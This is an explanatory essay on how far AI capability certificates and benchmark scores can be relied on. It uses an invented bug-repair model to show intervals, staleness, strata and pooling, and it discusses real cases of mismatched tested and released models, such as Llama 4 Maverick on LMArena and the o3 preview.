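# Capability certificates for AI models: what a test score vouches for, when it expires and how a router should discount it

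## What a capability certificate claims and how it goes out of date

A capability certificate is an attested record that a specific AI system reached a given score on a given kind of task on a given date. Companies now choose among many AI models that differ in price and skill, and few can test every model on every job themselves. A certificate lets them use someone else's test results. How much they can rely on those results, and for how long, depends on what the tester measured and what has changed since.

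In an invented example, a testing laboratory gave a model, M, 400 faulty Python programs on 1 March 2026, and M repaired 312 of them (78%). In 240 programs the bug was in a single file, and M repaired 216 of those (90%). The other 160 needed changes to several files, and M repaired 96 (60%). The laboratory, which signs a statement of these figures, is the issuer. The company that sells access to M and shows the statement to customers is the holder. Anyone who acts on the score is a relying party. The task family is the defined set of tasks from which the laboratory drew its sample, here repairs of Python bugs, and the score applies only to that set.

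Any score from a sample depends partly on which items were drawn. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.78 × 0.22/400), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 74 to 82%. It accounts for the fact that another 400 bugs from the same source, given to the same M on the same day, would have produced a somewhat different score. The interval does not widen with time, so someone who reads the certificate in December still sees 74 to 82%, whatever has happened to M since the test.

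No single standard exists for a capability certificate. Benchmark tables, model cards, audit reports and signed agent credentials each serve part of its purpose. A benchmark is a fixed test run on many models, and a benchmark table lists their scores, usually without the test conditions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for results, describes those conditions as missing or scattered across papers, log files and code repositories. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so a relying party had no second score to compare it with.

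Model cards and system cards are a developer's own account of its model. Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries that cover capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. They give readers a general view of a model, but the issuer and holder are the same company, and a customer who needs Python bugs fixed may not find the relevant score. Audit reports come from outsiders and usually concern one property. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", which fits a capability certificate equally well.

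Signed agent credentials come closest in form to a capability certificate. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that contains a benchmark's name, its version and a score, all digitally signed by the issuer. The certificates in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) bind an agent to a model version and a list of tools, but contain no test score.

### What produces a score

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights for a narrower purpose, such as writing code in one company's style. For most customers, the provider keeps the weights on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to a model name.

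Such a name can be a snapshot, meant to denote one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider may point at newer versions. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A score measured under that name in September therefore describes a version the name no longer points to. The wording of a name doesn't reliably indicate which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, whereas the almost identical `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version.

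The serving stack sits between the weights and the customer. It consists of the hardware, the numerical precision of the calculations, the software that distributes requests, the safety filters and the default settings. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name, but it reserves the right to change the serving stack and warns that doing so occasionally produces small differences in behaviour.

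The tester also adds a harness, which is the prompts, tools, time limits and grading code around a model in a test. M's harness determined whether the model could run a program before submitting a repair, how long it could work on each bug, and what counted as a successful repair. "M scored 78%" is therefore shorthand for the score of the whole tested system, meaning everything that produced the result, from the weights to the prompts.

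The relying party is often software, such as a router that sends each request to one of several models according to expected quality and cost. If M is cheap and a rival is expensive, a router might send Python bugs to M because of its 78% score and keep the rival for harder work. Unlike a human buyer, who may notice that a certificate is nine months old and ask questions, a router will apply the score to every request until someone programs it to do otherwise.

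### What can change after the test date

The signed statement about M stays as it was on 1 March, but the tested system, the test and the work people apply the score to can all change in ways that make the statement out of date.

A provider can change a tested system in two ways. In a service change, it delivers the same weights differently, for example behind a stricter safety filter that blocks some legitimate bug reports. In a replacement, it changes the weights, whether or not it changes the name. Facchini uses the terms version drift and product drift for much the same division. Of the four models Facchini tested, only one was still offered under its old name after a year, and it no longer gave the same pattern of results. Relying parties also change the system, since few of them reproduce the issuer's prompts and tools. Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools,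 have more parts that can change. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes memories that fill with outdated assumptions and tools whose interfaces change meaning without notice.

The test also becomes less informative over time, but for different reasons. Once the 400 bugs and their fixes circulate on the web, they can enter the training data of later models, which may then recall a repair instead of working it out. A test can also become so easy for new models that it no longer separates them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a total score is not enough to distinguish either process from a real gain in ability. Answer keys go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked factual benchmarks against current information and found keys that marked correct answers wrong. BoolQ, an older question set, was the most out of date. None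 of this changes M's original result of 312 repairs, but running the same 400 bugs again in December may not bring the certificate up to date, and a newer model's 85% on them may not mean that it is better than M.

A certificate can go out of date even when the model is frozen and the test is sound, because the work can change. Suppose a team finds M reliable on small repairs and starts giving it larger ones, until three quarters of its requests involve several files. If M still repairs 90% of single-file bugs and 60% of multi-file bugs, the team should now expect it to repair 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60 = 67.5% overall, well below the interval on the certificate. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives this kind of adaptation by users as one reason evidence about AI systems ages quickly.

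The subject matter of a test also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) isolated this effect by testing fixed models on material sorted by date. As the material became more recent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting scientific citations and better at answering questions about the news. In both cases, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. The same held across 19 openly available models and 12 dated collections of tasks, where the error grew smoothly as the evidence aged.

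Their result on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, is closer to M's work. The error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evidence was twelve months old instead of one. Leaked problems could produce a similar pattern, since older problems have had longer to enter training data. But recent scores still predicted better than a long-run average after Thomas and colleagues accounted for training cutoff dates, so leakage is probably not the whole explanation.

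### Stale certificates and false ones

If the laboratory counted honestly and correctly, the claim "M repaired 312 of 400 bugs on 1 March 2026" will always be true. But a relying party needs a claim about the present, such as "M repairs about 78% of Python bugs". Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, observes that writers slip from the past-tense claim to the present-tense one without noticing. A dated result remains evidence about the system tested, but it supports fewer conclusions as time passes. Often nobody can say which system that was. Iacono examined 40 studies, chosen for variety rather than at random, and only seven identified the model precisely.

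A certificate is stale when a relying party can no longer assume that it describes what the provider serves, and false when its figure is wrong for the model now being served. A certificate can be stale without being false, or false without being stale. Suppose the holder announces on 1 June that the name M now leads to new weights. The certificate is stale from that day. A retest in July might find 78% again, which would mean the old score was still right, even though nobody was entitled to rely on it after the announcement. Now suppose the provider had instead quietly altered a filter in April and M's success rate had fallen to 70%. The certificate would then be false, but relying parties would still have what looks like a good reason to trust it.

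Facchini found a case in which a bias persisted after the evidence for it had gone out of date. In mock investment decisions, models from five providers favoured founders from elite universities in every one of 16 runs over 13 months. An auditor who reported that bias in 2025 would still have been right in 2026 that it existed. But the size of the effect had changed, and most of the audited models were no longer available by the original route, so the report's figures would no longer have reliably described what a customer could buy.

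Stale scores can also be too low. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, handled images. The models' names stayed the same, and the company advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Any certificate of the models' visual skills based on tests from those three days understated what the fixed models could do.

A false certificate needs to be corrected or withdrawn, but a stale one can still be used with less weight until somebody pays for a new test. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose that every score carry a validity window, after which its reliability drops to a floor that stands for "uncertain, not disproved". They suggest windows ranging from weeks for ratings by crowds of annotators to no limit for mathematical proofs, and leave measuring the actual decay to later research. Even without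 those measurements, "uncertain, not disproved" is the right description, because a relying party can learn much more about M from four hundred graded repairs by its predecessor than from no repairs.

### Certificates of ability and of inability

M's certificate is one of ability. It records that M repaired 78% of the bugs under the laboratory's harness, and it stops being a good guide if M's performance falls. Relying parties also use certificates of inability, which state that a system cannot do something. They want these mostly for safety, for example to conclude that a model would not help someone planning a cyberattack. A certificate of inability becomes unreliable when performance rises, which can happen without any change to the weights.

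Ability is logically easier to prove than inability. The laboratory can show that M can repair a bug by finding one harness under which it does, but to show that M cannot repair the 64 multi-file bugs it failed on, it would have to rule out every better prompt, additional tool and longer time limit, including those nobody has devised yet. A customer who keeps a fixed copy of M and the laboratory's harness on a private machine protects the claim of ability against changes in the tested system. This does not protect the claim of inability, because someone else's new tool may let M repair those bugs.

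Some failures reflect a test's token or time limits rather than a model's inability. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 11 models received the same prompt with a limit of 1,500 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Eight of them failed to return a valid answer, but with a limit of 8,000 tokens all 11 did. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares small models under five harnesses and scores a run as zero if it runs out of time. In 58 such runs the required files were already on disk when time ran out, so the experimenters graded those files separately to distinguish late work from work the system could not do.

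The effect matters more on harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested leading models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance, and let them submit answers repeatedly. It also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests with even larger budgets. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, difficult expert questions and command-line tasks, and less elsewhere. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test that keeps its old budget may understate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last.

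The models in the experiment learned whether each answer was correct, which was a generous condition. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked has that information, as does a programmer with a good set of tests, but a patient with a medical question does not. With this feedback, repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks.

A tester can still support part of an inability claim by limiting it to a stated budget and set of tools. "M repaired none of these bugs within one million tokens, with these tools" can be checked, and it is useful against someone limited to the same resources. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance as a curve over the budget. A curve that has flattened is more reassuring than one still climbing, although they caution that a time or step limit can flatten it artificially.

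*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a certificate with this structure. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a given model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. A new tool that lets the agent alter a database could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to get a new one. The ceiling concerns how much the agent does without its user rather than how skilled it is, but like a ceiling on skill, it fails when the agent turns out to do more than the certificate allows for.

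Failed repairs and complaints will show when M's 78% is too high. But if the router lists M as unfit for multi-file repairs, it sends M none of them, so it gets no results that could show the entry is out of date.

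## Choosing the task family that a score may speak for

A router can treat M's multi-file repairs separately only because the laboratory counted them separately. Nobody could recover the 90% and 60% rates from the total score of 312 out of 400 alone. The issuer therefore has to decide before the test which tasks the score will cover and how to divide them.

### Drawing the boundary

The issuer starts by naming the population of tasks that the claim will cover. "Coding" is too broad to list or sample fairly. "Repairs of reported bugs in Python programs" is closer, though it leaves open whose programs they are and how large. Inclusion rules settle such questions. M's laboratory might accept a bug only if someone reported it in a public repository during 2025 and it comes with a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. This rule makes grading easy, but it narrows the claim by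 excluding vague complaints for which nobody has written a test. A company that mostly receives such complaints therefore learns little from M's 78%.

The next step is to divide the population into strata, which are groups of tasks with similar success rates. Good strata separate easy tasks from hard ones and let a relying party tell in advance where a new task belongs. The second requirement is a problem for M's certificate, which separates single-file repairs from those that change several files. The laboratory can tell them apart because it has the accepted repair, but a router has only the bug report. If one in five of the bugs that the router takes for single-file repairs needs changes to several files, M will repair 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of them instead of 90%.

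Finally, the issuer samples at random within each stratum and reports each stratum's count, rate and interval. The usual interval formula assumes random sampling. If the laboratory took all its bugs from three convenient repositories, the bugs would resemble one another and the true uncertainty would be larger than the interval indicates.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks are a poor substitute for more tasks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, measured whether four openly available models could manage without particular "skills", which are instruction documents that agents load for specialised jobs. They treat the verdict as a certificate for one model and one skill. When a model repeated the same task, its scores agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it tried a second task written for the same skill, the figure was only 0.41. Their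 formula for the variance of the error is

σ²(task)/T + σ²(run)/(T × R)

where T is the number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. More runs shrink only the right-hand term. With three runs to spend on each skill, using them on three different tasks misclassified 11.4% of skills, against 16.1% for three runs of one task.

### Fitting the score to the user's own work

With the strata reported separately, M's certificate looks like this:

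| Stratum | Bugs | Repaired | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file | 240 | 216 | 90% | 86 to 94% |
| Multi-file | 160 | 96 | 60% | 52 to 68% |
| Both, in the laboratory's mix | 400 | 312 | 78% | 74 to 82% |

The 78% reflects the laboratory's mix of 60% single-file and 40% multi-file bugs. A user with a different mix can multiply the rate for each bug type by its share of their own work and add the results. If 80% of their work is multi-file, the expected rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

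The standard error also has to be weighted by each stratum's share. It is the square root of the sum, over strata, of share² × rate × (1 − rate) / number of bugs. Here the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, which gives an interval of 60 to 72%. This interval doesn't overlap with the one for the headline score, and it is wider because the estimate now depends mostly on 160 bugs instead of all 400.

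A different mix of bugs can also change which model is the better choice. Suppose a rival model repairs 76% of each kind of bug. M's headline score is two points higher, but this user should expect the rival to do better by ten points. M is the better choice only for users whose work is less than about 47% multi-file.

Reweighting assumes that the user's multi-file bugs resemble those in the laboratory's test. If "several files" meant two or three in the test and means twenty in the user's code, the 60% is the wrong number to start from. Reweighting also cannot supply a rate for work the laboratory never sampled. If a tenth of the user's jobs are database migrations and the rest follow the 80:20 mix, M's overall rate could be anywhere from 59% (if it fails every migration) to 69% (if it completes them all), before any allowance for sampling error.

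### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A certificate headed "Python bug repair" has low construct validity if success mostly depends on something else, such as following an awkward output format or recalling a published fix.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the question, covers 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. One of 29 experts coded each benchmark article, and a second reviewer recoded a random sample of 46. Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical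 tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles coded twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but small coding errors would not change the finding that random sampling is uncommon.

Reusing an existing exam as a benchmark can narrow what a score covers without anyone noticing. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on it is poor evidence of how the model would do on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, where language models struggle. The benchmark therefore excludes awkward arithmetic, although no benchmark developer wrote that rule down. For this reason Bean and colleagues recommend stating the scope and its exclusions,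 measuring the components of a composite ability separately, and testing format-following on its own where the format might affect the result.

A high score can also come from tasks that don't require the ability. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a task only if at least one other model did noticeably better with the skill document than without it. Only 52.6% of the tasks on which their main model scored 80% or more unaided passed this check, so nearly half of the apparent mastery came from tasks where nobody had shown that the skill mattered. M's laboratory could similarly check whether any of its "multi-file" bugs can be adequately repaired in one file.

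Some abilities may have few suitable tests. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) searched the descriptions of 103 agent benchmarks by keyword and found 8 that concerned authorisation, 11 on actions with serious consequences and 3 on the security of an agent's memory. The collection isn't exhaustive and a keyword search can miss relevant benchmarks, but an issuer asked to certify that an agent handles permissions properly may well have to build the task family from scratch.

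### How far one score predicts another

Testing every kind of work separately is expensive, so it would help if one broad score could stand in for many narrow ones. Factor analysis shows how far this is possible by testing how well a few hidden quantities explain why models' benchmark scores rise and fall together. If one quantity explains most of the variation, a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at the rest.

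Early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a single general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as having a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

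Recent work mostly supports a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that it explained almost 70%, although two smaller components also exceeded what random data would produce.

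The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on this regularity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model a single capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, the predictions explain 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

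That is impressive for one number per model, but it is much less precise than a direct test. Suppose scores on a bug-repair benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models. A prediction that explains 71% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of 20 × √0.29, or about 11 points. A test on 15 bugs would be about as precise for a model like M. The comparison also favors the index, because Ho and colleagues were describing how well their curve fitted scores they had already used to fit it.

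Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from comparing very unequal models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in a large collection of results from open models is mainly a proxy for model size. Adding size to the statistical model eliminated that factor and improved the fit. A router that chooses among this year's leading models is comparing models with much less of the variation in age and size that raises these correlations.

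The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once models specialised for reasoning arrived. This is weak evidence at most, because the study had only eight models for the earlier period and four for the later one.

### Where particular skills depart from the general score

There is better evidence that the ranking of models depends on the skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The domain scores keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and refit each model's capability using only the relevant tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*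 explains that a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 160 overall.

Even a ranking of models by general capability depends on which tests go into the index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' general index, while Epoch AI ranked Astra higher.

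Some of these differences follow developers' priorities. When Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the main component from the ECI data, which captured about half the variance, a weaker one remained. It favoured tests of agents over those of vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This component was of borderline statistical significance, and the analysis had to fill in many missing scores. However, Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) also found the software advantage in most generations of Claude, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A known strength or weakness therefore may not carry over to the next version either.

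Specific skills matter more, relative to overall ability, in some fields than in others. In multilingual tests, *DEPART* (2026) found that overall differences between models explained 66.7% of the variance in language understanding. In its other group of tasks, a model's strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks typically amounted to about 12 points, compared with about 6 for its overall level.

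*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. Its preferred structure has one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Under this structure, two models can have the same benchmark scores but different combinations of general and specific ability. Some kinds of training also appear to improve some specific abilities while weakening others. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to instruction-following and worse on the one specific to a test of informal reasoning, although the second estimate was much less stable.

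When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A buyer with dozens of models to consider can reasonably use a general index to discard most of them. The index is much less useful for choosing among the few that remain, because they are close in general ability and their specific strengths determine which does best. Among the four models in *Beyond Gain*, for example, overall strength explained only 0.4% of the variance in their unaided scores, while the interaction between model and skill explained 15%.

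Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as a measure of broad capability rather than of specific skills, and notes that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field. Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if no one has retested it. A certificate of a specific skill instead needs a fixed count from an identified test.

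A top general score doesn't establish that a model can do a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their organisation's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to staff. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that six newer and older models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), all fell short of the employee standard.

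### The price of narrow families, and how pooling lowers it

Certifying narrower task families makes scores less blunt, but it leaves fewer test tasks for each score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, an average of about 19 per domain. A model that completes 60% of 19 tasks has an interval of roughly 38 to 82%. Splitting the results by domain still showed that the overall leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, was weak at software engineering, but samples of that size can reveal only large differences. A tester needs nearly 400 tasks to measure a 60% success rate to within five points either way, or about 3,000 tasks to do so for eight narrow families.

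Partial pooling is a compromise between treating each family as an island and lumping them all together. It moves each stratum's observed rate part of the way towards the average of related strata, and moves it further when the stratum has little data:

estimate = w × r + (1 − w) × g, with w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here r is the stratum's observed rate and g is the average rate across the related strata. The sampling variance v is p(1 − p)/n for a stratum with n tasks, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between strata. If the true rates hardly differ, τ² is close to zero and the estimate is close to g. If they differ greatly, or if n is large, w approaches 1 and the estimate stays near r.

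Suppose the laboratory divides M's 160 multi-file bugs into eight kinds of 20 each, and M repairs 9 of the 20 that involve asynchronous code, or 45%. With p at the group's rate of 60%, v is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012, which gives a standard error of about 11 points. The laboratory estimates τ² by subtracting the sampling variance v from the variance of the eight observed rates. If that variance is 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points, τ² is 0.010. Then w is 0.010/0.022, or about 0.45, and the pooled estimate for asynchronous code is 0.45 × 45 + 0.55 × 60, or about 53%.

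The standard error falls to about √(w × v), or 7 points, which narrows the interval from 24–66% to 39–68%. The real gain is slightly smaller, because the formula treats g and τ² as known and eight strata give only a rough estimate of τ².

A single result deserves little weight. The variances from *Beyond Gain* are 0.046 between skills, 0.053 between tasks for the same skill and 0.036 between runs of the same task. The weight w on one run of one task is therefore 0.046/(0.046 + 0.053 + 0.036), or 0.34, and about two thirds of the estimate should come from the average over other skills. Running the same task three times raises w to 0.41, while running three different tasks once each raises it to 0.61.

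Pooling only helps if the strata are comparable, meaning that nobody had a good reason beforehand to expect one to be much harder than the others. M's single-file and multi-file bugs fail that condition, and their samples are large enough that pooling would help little anyway. The eight kinds of multi-file bug have smaller samples, but pooling them can hide a real weakness. If M really is bad at asynchronous code, the pooled estimate of 53% is too high, and a user whose work is mostly asynchronous would be better served by the plain 9 out of 20 and its wide interval. An issuer that publishes pooled estimates should therefore print the raw counts beside them, so that a relying party who knows more about its own work can pool differently or not at all.

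## Identifying exactly which system was tested

The counts on M's certificate are useful only to someone who can get the system that was tested, and sometimes that system is unavailable even on the day the certificate is issued. Suppose the holder wants a score ready for M's launch on 1 March, so it lets the laboratory test a pre-release version through a private connection, with no limit on reasoning time. The laboratory correctly counts 312 repaired bugs, but customers who sign up on launch day get a system with slightly different weights and a limit on reasoning time.

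A relying party can catch this mismatch only if the certificate identifies each part of the tested system, because changing any of them can change the score.

### The parts that move a score

A developer can use the same product name for two sets of weights even after training one of them further, perhaps to suit its graders.

Numerical precision is the number of bits the host uses for each weight. Using fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) notes that its Scout model fits on a single H100 chip at four bits per weight. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so the host has to round most of the weights. Rounding slightly shifts the probability of each possible next token. When two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick the other one, and everything it writes afterwards can differ.

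Reasoning effort controls how long a model works before it answers. In September 2026 OpenAI raised its published score for GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI then considered restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a level of reasoning effort that customers cannot buy.

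The system prompt contains standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. It now makes little difference to scores on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The programs use different prompts, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness of the model's word choice, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74 to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

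Tools matter much more. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The largest recent difference is on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, where Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. A certificate could truthfully list either score, but a customer without the stronger harness should expect something closer to 63%.

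Allowing more attempts can also raise a score without any change in the model. Suppose the laboratory had given M two tries at each bug and counted a success if either worked. If M had the same 78% chance on every bug and every try, it would have repaired 1 − 0.22², or 95%. If it always failed on the same 88 bugs, a second try would have added nothing. The real figure would lie between 78% and 95%, depending on how many of M's failures were due to chance. Averaging the results of several tries, by contrast, makes the score more precise without raising it on average.

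Developers often change several of these settings between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces the changes on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with a planning tool, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 without it. Anthropic averaged 5 trials for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67 to 71% on the full set, which is enough to change the order of models with close scores.

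### The Llama 4 Maverick that people voted for

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In the announcement, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena. Users of this website, also known as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, read two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

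The experimental version differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

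The score did not apply to the download because the tested model was different. Voters on LMArena judge every model in the same way, so extra compute or easier questions are not needed to explain the mismatch. "Customized model" suggests different weights, although a special system prompt could also produce longer and chattier answers. Either way, anyone who wrote "Maverick, 1417" gave the downloadable version a score based on votes for the customized one. LMArena therefore added the released version as a separate entry. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

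Selection can inflate a score even when the tested and released versions are identical. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Providers could withhold the scores they didn't like. If 27 equally good versions of M were each tested on their own 400 bugs, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A holder that published only that score would advertise about 82% for a model whose true rate is 78%.

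Many of this study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism and points out that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. That answers the complaint about unequal access, but picking the best of many scores biases the result even if every provider can do it.

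Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in force in April 2026, a provider must confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the public version. Arena can enforce this rule only if someone notices the difference.

### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. Both the model and the compute available to it changed in between. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the preview and the released model on the same 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of tasks that people find easy and AI systems found hard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the preview's scores, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives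 those of the released model.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |

Someone who read about the o3 preview's 88% score in December and bought o3 in April got a system that scored 35 points lower at medium effort. Compute accounts for about 12 of those points, because the preview's score fell by that much when ARC Prize cut its samples from 1,024 to 6 while keeping the model and puzzles the same. Most buyers also couldn't have afforded the 1,024-sample setting, which ARC Prize later estimated cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the 6-sample setting.

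The other 23 points are harder to attribute. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It was tuned for chat and other products, could take images as input, and had less compute available. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model directly on the benchmark. The public puzzles were separate from the private ones in the test, though practice with the format may well have helped. ARC Prize lists these differences without estimating how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to run both models with the same compute, and test a version of the preview that had never trained on the puzzles.

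Missing answers explain only a little of the gap. At medium effort the released model returned 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still 16 points below the preview's lower result. At high effort, too many answers were missing to determine a score. The model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, or about 30, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard, partly because answers that came back earlier tended to be more accurate.

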